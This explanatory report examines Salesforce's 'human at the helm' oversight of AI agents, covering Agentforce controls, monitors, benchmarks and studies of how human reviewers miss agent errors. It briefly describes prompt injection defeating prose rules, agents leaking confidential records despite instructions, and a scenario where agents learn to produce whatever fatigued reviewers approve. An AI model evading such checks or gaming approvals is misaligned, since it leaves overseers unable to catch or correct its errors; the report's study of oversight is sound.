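# Salesforce's "human at the helm" approach to overseeing AI agents

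## What "human at the helm" means and how it differs from "human in the loop"

"Human at the helm" is Salesforce's term for its approach to keeping people in charge of AI. Salesforce is an American company that sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. Under this approach, a person sets the AI's goal and limits, decides which situations it must hand back, watches for anomalies and is accountable for the results, but does not approve each action. The approach's main advocate is Paula Goldman, the company's first Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer. Salesforce created her office around 2018. In the Thriving on Overload podcast interview *Paula Goldman on trust patterns, intentional orchestration, enhancing human connection* (2025), she said the office reports to a board committee every quarter and recruits employees to try to break products.

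The idea now applies mainly to AI agents. These systems plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as resolving a customer's request, without a person approving each step. Salesforce has sold Agentforce, a product for building and running agents, since autumn 2024.

### Four places to put a person

Suppose a shop uses AI to handle refunds. With a *human in the loop*, a clerk approves each refund before it is paid. With a *human on the loop*, the system pays refunds automatically while a supervisor monitors it and can step in. With a *human over the loop*, a third term in general use, managers set the objectives and review overall performance, perhaps monthly, without checking individual refunds. With a *human at the helm*, a manager limits how much the agent may pay, lists the complaints that must go to a colleague, asks for an alert if refunds suddenly double, and takes responsibility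 for what the agent paid out.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which being "in the loop" and being "on the loop" differ in kind. A person in the loop is "constitutive" because the process produces no output without them. A person on the loop is "corrective" because the process runs anyway, though they can prevent, change or override its output. For example, if a clerk goes home sick, refunds stop if the clerk was in the loop but continue if the clerk was at the helm.

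### From copilots to agents

In September 2023, Current Analysis' *Generative AI Watch* (2023) still described Salesforce's processes as including a "human in the loop". Salesforce changed the phrase to "human at the helm" on 6 March 2024 in *Trusted AI Needs a Human at the Helm* (2024), a post on its news site. "Humans aren't always rowing the boat," the company wrote, "but we're very much steering the ship." It argued that people could not realistically engage in every AI interaction or review every output, and that system-wide controls would free them to focus on the items that most needed judgement.

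It gave three examples. The first is Prompt Builder, a tool for writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model. One prompt can shape millions of outputs, so the tool shows the prompt's author the likely result in near real time. The second is an audit trail, a stored record of what the AI did. It can alert a company when users have marked outputs "thumbs down" a certain number of times, and it also tallies less direct signals, such as how often users edit a draft before using it. The third is data controls, the permissions and classifications that determine which records people and models can access.

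These were controls for assistants. Salesforce's product at the time was Einstein Copilot, and the post emphasized that the name meant a copilot, not an autopilot. It mentioned agents only as something that assistants would "someday" become. Goldman made the same argument that April at a Fortune magazine conference in London. She said that having a person check before a machine made a consequential decision was "no longer good enough". She described a copilot instead, pointing out that the plane she took to London had not flown itself.

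In Goldman's example from that talk, a company generates a million emails, and the audit trail shows that staff consistently edited 50 of them before sending, which suggests a fault in the source article behind those 50. This illustrates steering by pattern well, but the pattern exists only because people read and corrected the drafts. The person at the helm was relying on people in the loop, and an agent that sends its own emails leaves no such corrections. She did expect that systems would detect anomalies themselves and prompt a person to take a second look.

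The move to agents took about half a year. On 26 June 2024, Salesforce presented its "human-at-the-helm patterns" in *How Salesforce Builds Trust in Our AI Products* (Salesforce, 2024). They included "mindful friction", deliberate pauses that make a user look before acting. Most of the examples still involved a user looking at a draft, but the company said the same patterns would govern fully autonomous agents. By 5 September, Sharon Goldman (2024) was reporting in *Marc Benioff has declared a ‘hard pivot’ to autonomous AI agents* that Salesforce's chief executive had changed the company's direction. Agentforce followed that autumn.

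Paula Goldman's later account of the phrase is partly right. On Thriving on Overload in August 2025, she recalled that Salesforce coined it "a couple of years ago", once it realised that AI able to carry out a task from start to finish needed something other than a human in the loop. The March 2024 post did mention AI taking actions on people's behalf, but its remedies assumed an employee working alongside the software. Salesforce then applied the phrase to a product that had no such employee.

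Her fullest definition comes from CXOTalk's online interview *Salesforce’s Chief Ethical and Humane Use Officer* (11 September 2026). A person working with an agent must be able to set its parameters in advance, understand when something is going wrong, and receive the anomalies it escalates. People remain "accountable and in control". Four days later she published *Manage the Machine*, a guide to dividing work between people and AI in fields from sales to law. Its conclusion is titled "Keeping Humans at the Helm of the AI Transformation".

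### Was "human in the loop" a Cold War phrase?

To support the contrast, Goldman told CXOTalk that "human in the loop" emerged from the Cold War, when defence systems became able to detect inbound missiles and someone had to settle which decisions the machine would make. Hill and Gerras's *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), an essay from the US Army War College, gives this account some support. Its introduction says that American leaders assured the public in those years that a "human in the loop" would always control nuclear weapons, though it cites no speech or document.

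The term "loop" comes from engineering. A control loop compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and uses the difference to correct it. *The human operator as a link in closed-loop control systems* (Beals, 1952), written from within the US Office of Naval Research, treated people as parts of such a circuit. NASA later published "Man in the Loop" (Smith, 1967), a volume in the series *Analysis and Design of Space Vehicle Flight Control Systems*. Smith's man in the loop was a pilot whose eyes and hands helped to stabilise the spacecraft. Official nuclear policy seems to have adopted the phrase much later. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* describes a sentence in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review as a first among the five recognised nuclear powers.

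In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) trace today's use of "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the operator prevents unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human feedback trains the model. Goldman's account fits the weapons history. She is right about the era and the military connection, but missile warning looks like one use of the phrase, not its source. The engineering history also makes her contrast between the loop and the helm less clear. Smith wrote in 1967 that the pilot had gone from "stabilizing element" to "systems manager", which is close to what Salesforce now calls the helm, and he described that role as inside the loop.

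### The argument from volume

Goldman argues that agents do too much for anyone to check each step, giving the example of an agent working through 50,000 data points. She adds that checking each step would defeat the point of having an agent. Because people must still be accountable for what the agent does, she concludes that control has to shift from individual steps to goals, limits and exceptions.

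Few people who study the subject dispute that agents produce too much for humans to review. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents generate intermediate actions and outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), which covers testing agents before release, calls full human review expensive, slow and inconsistent once it has to cover every transcript and tool call. It proposes "Human-on-the-Bridge" instead, in which experts put their knowledge into the tests beforehand. Hill and Gerras add a reason to be open about the change in the human's role. They argue that officers who must approve more than they can read will start approving in bundles, and the system becomes "on the loop" while everyone still calls it "in the loop". They quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets, who spent 20 seconds on each target and felt he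 contributed nothing beyond a stamp of approval. A manager who sets real limits and admits to not reading everything may well have more control than someone who approves each action in this way.

The claim that checking defeats the purpose is less secure, because it applies only to checking everything. A company can let an agent read freely and still require approval before it pays, deletes or promises something. Salesforce itself announced confirmation steps in June 2024 for actions such as changing data. Many practitioners are also in no hurry to loosen oversight. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports near-universal agreement among its interviewees that a human in the loop is the current default, though many expect a move to "on the loop". One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to release the human from the loop incrementally as confidence in the system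 grew. Growing confidence is a much better reason to give a system more freedom than the argument from volume, which is that people cannot keep up. Goldman leaves room for this better reason when she cites with approval a law-firm partner who treats AI like a junior employee and widens its scope after seeing results.

The argument depends on limits and alerts catching the errors that matter, but it does not establish that they will. Mitchell and colleagues accept the point about volume but conclude that people need to supervise an agent while it runs. They argue that nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do, so testing and output review will miss failures. If they are right, setting the course beforehand is necessary but far from sufficient. Accountability does not fill the gap, because making someone answerable for a bad refund gives that person no extra means of stopping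 it.

The approach also has a commercial premise, which is that people will not use AI they distrust and that visible oversight makes them trust it. *The next AI winter could be caused by users’ trust issues* (Rogelberg, 2024) reported Goldman's warning that problems of trust or adoption might cause the next "AI winter", a period when funding and interest in the field decline. By 2025 Goldman was describing a "virtuous loop" in which control leads to trust and trust leads to use. Salesforce cites its finding that 63% of workers say human oversight would build their trust in AI. It surveyed nearly 6,000 full-time knowledge workers in nine countries with the pollster YouGov in March and April 2024. HR Brew (2024) reported that 77% of respondents to the same survey expected to trust autonomous AI eventually, but only 10% already did.

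Those numbers explain why a software vendor would want a phrase like "human at the helm," but they are weak support for the arrangement itself. "Human oversight" could mean a clerk who reads every reply or a manager who reads none, and workers who find oversight reassuring may well be thinking of the clerk. The survey also measured what would make people trust AI, not whether the AI would be trustworthy.

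### Three cases

Goldman's example of what "human in the loop" came to mean is a person editing and sending an email that AI drafted. She calls this "fine", but not a model for agents. Yet the June 2024 post listed a confirmation step for generated emails among its human-at-the-helm features, so Salesforce has used the new label for the same arrangement it was supposed to replace.

An agent that answers "Where's my order?" by itself fits the definition best, because the question is routine and someone can decide beforehand what the agent may discuss and when it must stop. Goldman's favourite customer example, 1-800Accountant, works this way. The company does accounting for small businesses, and its agent tells clients whether their tax return has been filed but passes questions about tax strategy to a person, who is then in the loop for the rest of the conversation. The arrangement is weakest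 when the agent gives a wrong answer to an ordinary question. The exchange doesn't look exceptional, so no rule sends it to a person, and the company finds out from the audit trail or an angry customer.

When an agent searches 50,000 records and reports what it finds, nobody can verify each reading, as Goldman says. She would have the agent pass anomalies to its user. But an anomaly is a departure from a pattern, so if the agent misreads one kind of record the same way every time, the error won't appear as an anomaly. A lawyer who relies on the report for advice is in the loop for the advice and at the helm for the search, and is accountable for both but able to check only the advice. If the agent goes on to alter the records itself, even that check disappears. Goldman makes the same distinction, and urges companies to think through the possible failures before they let an agent "write and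 not just read".

### What the phrase adds, and what it leaves open

Existing terms already cover most of what Salesforce describes. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* divides "on the loop" into synchronous, asynchronous and anticipatory oversight, and most of Salesforce's approach would fall under the last two. Salesforce adds the combination of limits set in advance and a duty to take back the exceptions, with a named responsibility attached to both. "On the loop" usually suggests someone watching a screen, and "over the loop" someone reading a quarterly report. "At the helm" gives a manager deploying a first agent more useful advice than either phrase.

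The image fits the definition badly, though, because a helmsman steers all the time. One CXOTalk viewer, a sailor, said he makes a plan before he reaches the water but also monitors and adjusts as the wind changes. He asked how best to make the plan, so Goldman's answer covered goals, forbidden topics and tripwires set beforehand. The definition does not specify how closely anyone must watch after that. Smith set a stricter condition for pilots, who had to be actively monitoring a control loop already before they could take it over.

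The phrase has also taken on a broader meaning since 2024, when it referred to product features. The website for *Manage the Machine* promises people early in their careers that they can stay "at the helm" of the transformation of work. That is a claim about their career prospects and has little to do with features such as audit trails. It also fits poorly with the job cuts that Salesforce has linked to its agents.

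The human at the helm could be the administrator who configures an agent, the manager responsible for its results or the end user who deals with it. Salesforce's descriptions have varied. In March 2024 it seemed to be whoever wrote the prompt or read the audit trail, and in June it was mostly the user with a draft on the screen. Armita Peymandoust, a senior vice-president at Salesforce, speaks of a "high-level supervisor" overseeing a whole digital team. Goldman says that "we are all managers of AI agents", and she replied "We are. We have to be" when her interviewer asked who was really at the helm if AI also shapes a leader's strategy.

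Her advice to chief executives is more concrete. She says nobody would open a shop with no one in charge, and she describes companies where the IT department sets basic standards while the people closest to the work set the rules for each use. The phrase "human at the helm" assigns control to one person, but this arrangement divides it among several people in at least two departments. If an administrator sets a refund limit badly, the service manager may see only a healthy monthly total, and the employee who handles escalations never deals with the customers the agent wrongly turned away.

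## The controls Salesforce built to keep people in charge

The patterns that Salesforce announced in June 2024 relied on an employee watching the screen. Many of its later controls are meant to make up for the lack of one when an Agentforce agent works alone.

### Pauses for a person at the screen

Salesforce grouped its "human-at-the-helm patterns" of June 2024 into five categories. *Mindful friction* makes users pause at points where their judgement matters. *Awareness of AI* covers signs that AI is in use, such as a "sparkles" icon on generative features. *Bias and toxicity safeguards* include standing instructions to a model not to produce offensive text. *Explainability and accuracy* includes citations, which let a user check an answer against its source. *Hallucination reduction* limits what a model may generate, so it has fewer chances to make things up.

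Of these controls, mindful friction depends most on a person, and Salesforce's examples are small. When AI proposes a marketing segment (a group of customers to target), the boxes for demographic attributes start unchecked. A marketer who wants to select by age has to tick the box, so a stereotype in the model's suggestion doesn't enter the campaign unnoticed. The "send" button for an AI-written email has the same colour and font as "edit" and "regenerate", because people would be tempted to press a highlighted "send" before reading the email. The confirmation steps Salesforce planned for changes to data are another example.

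The box is unchecked by default, so it protects customers even if the marketer does nothing. A confirmation step helps only if the user reads what they are confirming, and giving the options equal colours only removes a nudge toward one of them. None of these controls helps when an agent answers a customer and no employee is watching the conversation.

Salesforce's *Trusted AI and Agents Impact Report* (2025) extends mindful friction to agents. Its examples include explicit approval for sensitive tasks and flags on outputs that deviate from the norm, especially in finance and healthcare, where errors do the most harm. The report also calls "human at the helm" Salesforce's "version of 'Human in the Loop'", which is hard to reconcile with the contrast Goldman has since drawn between the two.

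### How Agentforce handles a request

An Agentforce agent works from a set of topics, each covering one kind of job. A topic contains actions, which are the tools for the job, and instructions on how to use them, according to Salesforce's *5 Ways To Build Trustworthy AI Agents*. Salesforce calls topics "subagents" on its 2026 pages. A shop's service agent might have topics for order status, warranties, returns, refunds and exchanges, and would send everything else to a person's queue.

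Goldman's example of 1-800Accountant shows the sequence, though she has described only which questions go to the agent and which to a person, so the settings here are a plausible reconstruction. Suppose a client asks whether the firm has filed her tax return. Agentforce compares the message with its topics and picks the one for return status. An administrator writes the topic's instructions in ordinary language. Salesforce's *Explore Agentforce Guardrails and Trust Patterns*, a lesson on its training site, recommends openings such as "Always…" and "Never…", so one instruction might be "Always confirm the client's identity first". The topic also includes an action that looks up the filing record, but none for amending a return, so the agent cannot amend one. The agent runs the lookup and tells the client that her return was filed on Tuesday.

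The client then asks whether she should turn her business into a corporation to cut her tax bill. The conversation moves to an accountant, either because no topic covers tax strategy or because the only instruction in the topic that does is to escalate. Salesforce's *Define the Agent Guardrails*, a lesson built around a fictional resort, advises companies to list the keywords and requests that should trigger escalation. It also advises sending the employee a summary of the conversation so the client doesn't have to repeat herself.

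Throughout, the audit trail records what the agent did, why it did it and which data it used. The trail is part of the Einstein Trust Layer, Salesforce's security and privacy software for AI, which also flags toxic responses.

A question that covers two topics would be harder to handle. The client might ask why her refund is smaller than last year's, which concerns her return and, indirectly, tax strategy. If Agentforce classifies this as a question about return status, the agent may improvise an explanation, and no rule will trigger a handoff to the accountant.

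Reading logs one at a time gives a manager little idea of how thousands of conversations are going. Salesforce had this problem with an early agent that emails potential customers. By default, the agent sent its emails in delayed batches so that a sales manager could read them first. It also copied the manager on every email, which did nothing to reduce the number to read. The company admitted in its 2025 impact report that it was difficult to get an overall view because the emails were stored in individual customers' records, and that it was still developing dashboards.

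Salesforce introduced a dashboard called Command Center with Agentforce 3 in June 2025. It tracks measures such as response times, errors and escalations across agents and can send alerts. At 1-800Accountant, a jump in escalations about tax return status might reveal a broken connection to the filing records, but a small, steady share of bad answers about refunds would not show up.

### Rules in software and rules in prose

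Some of these controls are deterministic, meaning ordinary software applies them and gives the same result every time. If an agent doesn't have permission to open a record, the database blocks the request, whatever the agent has concluded. An administrator can cap how often an agent emails people, and the software enforces the cap. The sales agent's emails also disclose that AI wrote them. The employee overseeing the agent can edit the disclosure near the top, but nobody can remove the one below the signature.

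Topic instructions work differently, because a language model reads them together with the customer's messages and any retrieved records, then generates a response from all of that text. An instruction such as "Never discuss another client's return" makes a disclosure less likely but not impossible. The model may stop following the rule in a long conversation or misjudge whether it applies. Attackers exploit the same weakness through prompt injection, in which they disguise outside text as an instruction. Escalation has the same weakness, because Salesforce tells customers to put their escalation rules in the topic instructions. The agent often has to detect that it needs help before any person learns of the problem.

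*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of such an instruction. The Salesforce researchers filled two test copies of the company's software with invented records and connected nine language models to them. They then asked the models for information an agent should refuse to reveal, such as other customers' order details or unpublished pricing strategies. With a standard prompt, which didn't tell the models to keep anything secret, no model refused more than 3% of the time.

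The results were more worrying after the researchers added explicit guidelines. GPT-4o mini refused 63% of the requests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best performer on ordinary tasks, refused only 24%. In conversations of several turns, those figures fell to 48% and 21%. Gemini's completion rate for legitimate customer-facing tasks also fell with the guidelines in place, from 39% to 33% on single requests. These models are now old, but the experiment is a good argument for permissions. The agents could search the customer records freely. If the software had withheld other customers' records, an agent that ignored its instructions would not have exposed them.

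Salesforce has since moved more of its rules into software. In late 2025, it introduced Agent Script, a language for specifying how an agent works. *Salesforce Koa* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a script defines the subagents, the tools each subagent may use, the kinds of input each action accepts and a router that directs requests. Software can then hide every tool that doesn't belong to the active subagent. A script also contains instructions in natural language, so a model still interprets part of it.

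Salesforce has also changed its sales pitch. In 2024 it made a "hard pivot" to autonomous agents. In *Salesforce Advances Agent Fabric*, an announcement reposted by the trade association BIIA, the company now promotes "guided determinism" and concedes that "not every business process needs to be fully agentic".

Agent Identity, a software control that Salesforce announced on 3 December 2026, lets users give an agent narrower access than they have themselves, according to *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (Dotson, 2026). Desiree Motamedi, the company's chief marketing officer, gave the example of an agent that can draft an email but cannot send it until she has reviewed it. Such permissions can also apply to agents from other companies. When Salesforce (2026) announced a closer link with ChatGPT on 2 December, it promised that its existing permissions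 and approvals would cover work that employees delegate there.

Some violations depend too much on context for a permission to catch. For messages from outside agents, Salesforce has built A2X Guard, a model that reads the conversation and the company's written policies, then passes each message, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Joseph, Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested it themselves in *Guarding the Agentic Conversation*. It caught 75% of violations and wrongly flagged about one harmless message in 43, while a general-purpose model wrongly flagged one in three. They argue that at the general-purpose model's rate, review queues overflow and teams turn the safeguard off. A2X Guard's low rate of false alarms makes human review practical, but it misses a quarter of violations, so it can't replace permissions.

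### How often agents complete the work

Huang and colleagues also tested agents on 19 ordinary sales and service tasks. For each task, they wrote 100 queries for a company that sells to businesses and another 100 for one that sells to consumers. The best model completed 58% of tasks when the request came in a single message. When a simulated customer revealed the details bit by bit, the best result was 35%. The researchers examined 20 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failures in these conversations and found that in nine, the agent had not obtained all the information it needed.

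*CRMWeaver* (2025) used extra training and a long-term memory to raise a small model's score on the same benchmark from about 20% to 56% in one setting and 57% in the other, roughly level with the best earlier result.

In October 2026, Salesforce researchers published a stricter test. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) gave 16 systems 555 tasks in nine areas of business. Each task had its own conditions, such as actions the agent had to take or avoid and the state in which it had to leave the records. A system passed a task only if it met every condition. Scores ranged from 64% to 84%, but they can't be compared directly with the 2025 results because the tasks differ too much. Customer support, the kind of work 1-800Accountant gives its agent, was the hardest area, with an average score of 56% and a top score of 68%.

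In one failed run, an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. Its reply was acceptable and it had used the right tools in the right order. Only the customer's loyalty balance, 310 points instead of 155, showed the error. For the four systems Banerjee and colleagues examined this way, grading the replies alone overstated success by about 11 percentage points. A manager who audits an agent by reading its conversations would also overestimate its success.

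The systems were better at avoiding forbidden actions than at finishing the job. On the 165 tasks that included prohibitions, they respected the prohibitions in 91% of attempts but met all the conditions in only 67%. The 91% partly overstates how well they followed rules, because an agent that does nothing breaks none. However, the researchers also counted forbidden actions that the software had rejected as violations, though these would have done no damage. The systems were also inconsistent. The leading one, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 86% over three rounds but passed only 78% of the tasks every time. On a separate set of 97 tasks, Chen and colleagues report 87% for Koa, Salesforce's own model, and 91% for the best rivals.

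Salesforce ran most of these tests, using invented records and simulated customers. The tests also leave out the person overseeing the agent. An agent that fails a third of its tasks but hands every failure to an employee may well be safer than one that fails a sixth and reports each failure as a success.

### Decisions reserved for people

In the August 2025 version of its AI Acceptable Use Policy, Salesforce (2025) forbids customers to use its AI for automated decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects" unless a person makes the final decision and considers factors beyond the AI's recommendation. The customer must also be open about the AI's role and the logic involved. A violation counts as a material breach of the customer's contract.

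The wording resembles Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, whose recitals give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Salesforce still requires a "human in the loop" for such decisions, although it calls its general approach "human at the helm". The requirement to consider other factors is a sensible attempt to prevent rubber-stamping, but it is a contract term, and whether the person follows it depends on the customer.

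Outside those cases, customers have more latitude. Salesforce says on its 2026 pages that customers can adjust the oversight settings to their tolerance for risk, and that people can review or intervene "when needed". It also says that people "remain responsible for final decisions" on higher-impact actions, but this is a weaker requirement than having people make those decisions.

### Testing and review before release

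Before launching Agentforce, Salesforce tested its agents with more than 8,000 adversarial inputs, which are messages designed to make them misbehave. *5 Ways To Build Trustworthy AI Agents* gives that figure but doesn't say how many of the inputs succeeded, so it shows how much testing Salesforce did without establishing that the agents were safe.

In the review process described in the 2025 impact report, product teams answer questions about a planned feature, and staff from Goldman's office score the answers to find the riskiest products. The staff assess each of those products' risks with and without the proposed remedies, then file unresolved problems as bugs in the company's engineering system. Each bug has a severity score and a deadline, and a serious one can delay or block a launch. This gives ethical objections the same standing as security faults, which an advisory committee could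 not do.

Reviewers of the sales agent identified the lack of an overall view as a weakness of the current version and put improvements on the product's roadmap. So Salesforce had an agent that emailed strangers on a company's behalf before it had a good way to supervise many of those emails at once. The report also lists data masking, which hides personal details before text reaches an outside model, as a safeguard for agents, but Salesforce has disabled it for agents, according to a footnote.

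By 2026, Salesforce also listed ISO/IEC 42001 among its governance measures. This international standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so meeting it does not show that a particular agent answers correctly.

### How much of the AI Harness exists

On 10 September 2026, Salesforce announced the Trusted Enterprise AI Harness, which is meant to bring these controls together. Its six parts cover context, agency, action, governance, security and models. Alongside them, an AI Control Plane would let a company register all its agents, including those from other suppliers, in one place, where it could also set their identities and policies, observe their behaviour and control their cost.

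Much of this is a new arrangement of existing products. Salesforce says many of the underlying technologies are available now, including Agentforce, Data 360 and Agent Fabric. It had already described Agent Fabric as a "control plane" for agents from several suppliers. The new capabilities and the single interface are due to start arriving in "early fiscal FY28", which means February 2027 at the earliest (Keenan, 2026, *Rohan Kumar's Enterprise Harness Just Became a Product*).

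Keenan, whose firm is a paid adviser to Salesforce, adds that ServiceNow and Microsoft already sell comparable control planes. He quotes Rohan Kumar, Salesforce's platform chief, as saying of security and cost control that "there are things we need to go build". Three months later, Salesforce announced Agent Identity, which supplies part of the missing security.

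## Whether people can supervise agents this way

Salesforce's permissions and other software limits work whether or not anyone is paying attention. The rest of the approach depends on a person reading an alert or an escalated case and acting on it. This gives people control only if the limits cover most of the agent's failures, the alerts flag the rest, and the person has the time, knowledge and power to act.

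In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) share Goldman's preference for reviewing only exceptions. They would call in a person only when an action is high-stakes, the model's confidence is low or the case is unlike earlier ones. They add that these triggers must be precise.

### What the alarms let through

The figures in this example are invented. An agent holds 10,000 customer conversations a day and mishandles 1% of them. Alarms catch 80% of those and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. In the right-hand column, the alarms are the same but the agent makes half as many errors.

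| | 1% go wrong | 0.5% go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations a day | 100 | 50 |
| Bad conversations flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Good conversations flagged | 198 | 199 |
| Cases to review | 278 | 239 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 29% | 17% |
| Bad conversations that pass unseen | 20 | 10 |
| Review time at three minutes each | 14 hours | 12 hours |

Reading all 10,000 conversations would take 500 hours, so the alarms save a lot of work. Both invented rates are slightly better than those Salesforce's A2X Guard achieved in the company's own test.

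The better agent is harder to supervise in one respect. It makes half as many errors, but the review work falls by only a seventh because most alarms come from good conversations. Only about one alarm in six is now real, so a reviewer who has just dismissed five will reasonably expect the next to be false too. The company could make the alarms less sensitive, but they would miss more bad conversations.

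Finding the 20 bad conversations that aren't flagged takes far more work. A manager who read 100 random unflagged conversations every day would spend five hours a day on them and find a bad one about every five days.

### Recognising an error

The example assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad conversation on reading it. Researchers doubted this long before there were AI agents. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). False alarms often cause disuse, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which also describes "errors of omission", when people miss problems that an aid did not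 flag. Human at the helm invites both disuse and errors of omission, because frequent false alarms teach reviewers to ignore the system, and the absence of a flag suggests that a conversation is fine.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people oversee an agent that wrote Python code. Each person completed six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In two others, it failed the automatic checks and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, it passed the checks but contained a hidden fault, such as a failure in an unusual case. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

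Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They easily identified the faults that the checks had exposed, which is good evidence for using alarms that identify the specific problem. But the hidden faults they missed are a reason to be wary of relying on people to notice what the alarms don't catch.

In this experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. People who rated themselves advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults, against 17% for beginners, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Programming knowledge helped more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference.

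A visible failure also seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reviewer may miss real problems that follow a run of false alarms.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied something closer to reading an audit trail. They ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

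The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of its steps and 65% when shown a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. Many participants who accepted a wrong answer said the process looked reasonable, so an audit trail that records every step can reassure a reviewer without helping them find the mistake.

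For the third study, the researchers built a better display, with a checklist linked to the evidence. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from no longer rejecting two correct ones. Participants found errors faster with the new display, but their confidence when they accepted a wrong answer was also higher, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. A company that judged the display by speed and user confidence would therefore have considered it a success. The study had only twelve participants, too few to settle the size of these effects.

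If the reviewer in the invented example also recognised 13 of every 24 errors, they would catch about 43 of the 80 bad conversations that the alarms flagged, so the company would correct fewer than half of the day's 100 errors. The real figure could be higher or lower, since judging a customer conversation is a different task, but a reviewer who sees only flagged conversations can catch at most 80 of the errors and may catch far fewer.

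### Attention and skill over time

These experiments each lasted one session, while a supervisor may do the job for years. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention, and people who no longer do the underlying work lose the skill they need to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues criticise Salesforce for discussing people's roles without considering how people behave during sustained use. Goldman has since partly agreed, telling CXOTalk that overreliance and what some call "skill decay" are real problems.

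Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of their evidence on skill loss concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. That evidence makes a decline in supervisors' skills likely but does not measure it. Such a decline would also be hard to see. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before any particular failure gets through. The absence of known failures is therefore weak evidence that reviewers are reading carefully.

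Reviewer fatigue complicates the sensible idea of giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. Cheng and Cheng suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, a company may be able to automate those actions safely. But tired reviewers also approve actions repeatedly, so a run of approvals may not show that the actions are safe. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse case, in which developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents to produce whatever tired people will approve.

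They propose several remedies:

- Plant known errors among the cases and check whether reviewers catch them.
- Watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.
- Rotate reviewers between tasks and enforce breaks.
- Have people regularly do the underlying work without AI.

Planting errors seems especially useful when real errors are rare, because it measures attention directly and gives reviewers something to find. Dissanayake and colleagues offer some indirect support. Their participants fixed 28% of hidden faults in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done, though practice may explain part of the improvement. Planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to punish reviewers.

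Reviewers need to be able to get an agent fixed, as well as pay attention to its errors. A reviewer can correct the same bad answer in 40 conversations, but the agent will keep giving it until somebody changes its instructions. If that person works in another department, the reviewer needs a quick way to reach them or to suspend the agent. Mitchell and colleagues also advise companies to remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. A reviewer with a quota of 278 cases a day has little reason to spend ten minutes on one of them.

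### Whether added pauses help

Salesforce's "mindful friction" is based on the idea that interrupting people makes them think. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise recommends an extra click or a disclaimer at critical points. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on how people rely on AI advice, reports that attempts to improve this reliance have had mixed results.

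In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested pauses that required more than a click. They gave 214 people five office writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted errors in three of the tasks. Before the final review, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no added questions.

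The group given the assumptions questions had the lowest rate of accepting faulty work, and according to the abstract, these questions reduced overreliance most effectively. But the difference was statistically significant only against the "what if" group, not against people who had no pause. The accuracy results are even harder to interpret. The assumptions group had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, its odds of judging a draft correctly were less than half those of the group with no pause. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that either exercise works better than no pause. Participants also considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although that group accepted faulty work most often, so a company cannot rely on staff preferences to choose its pauses.

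There is better support for pauses that make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to do this. But Ghosh and colleagues note that in earlier work, users often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. That is awkward for a software company, which has to persuade customers to buy products with these pauses.

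### Who steers when AI supplies the information

During the CXOTalk interview in September 2026, a viewer named Swami Vaidyanathan asked Goldman, if AI-generated information shapes the thinking of the human at the helm, "who is actually setting the strategy, the human or the AI?" He also asked how people could meaningfully stay at the helm when AI brings together more information than a leader can process.

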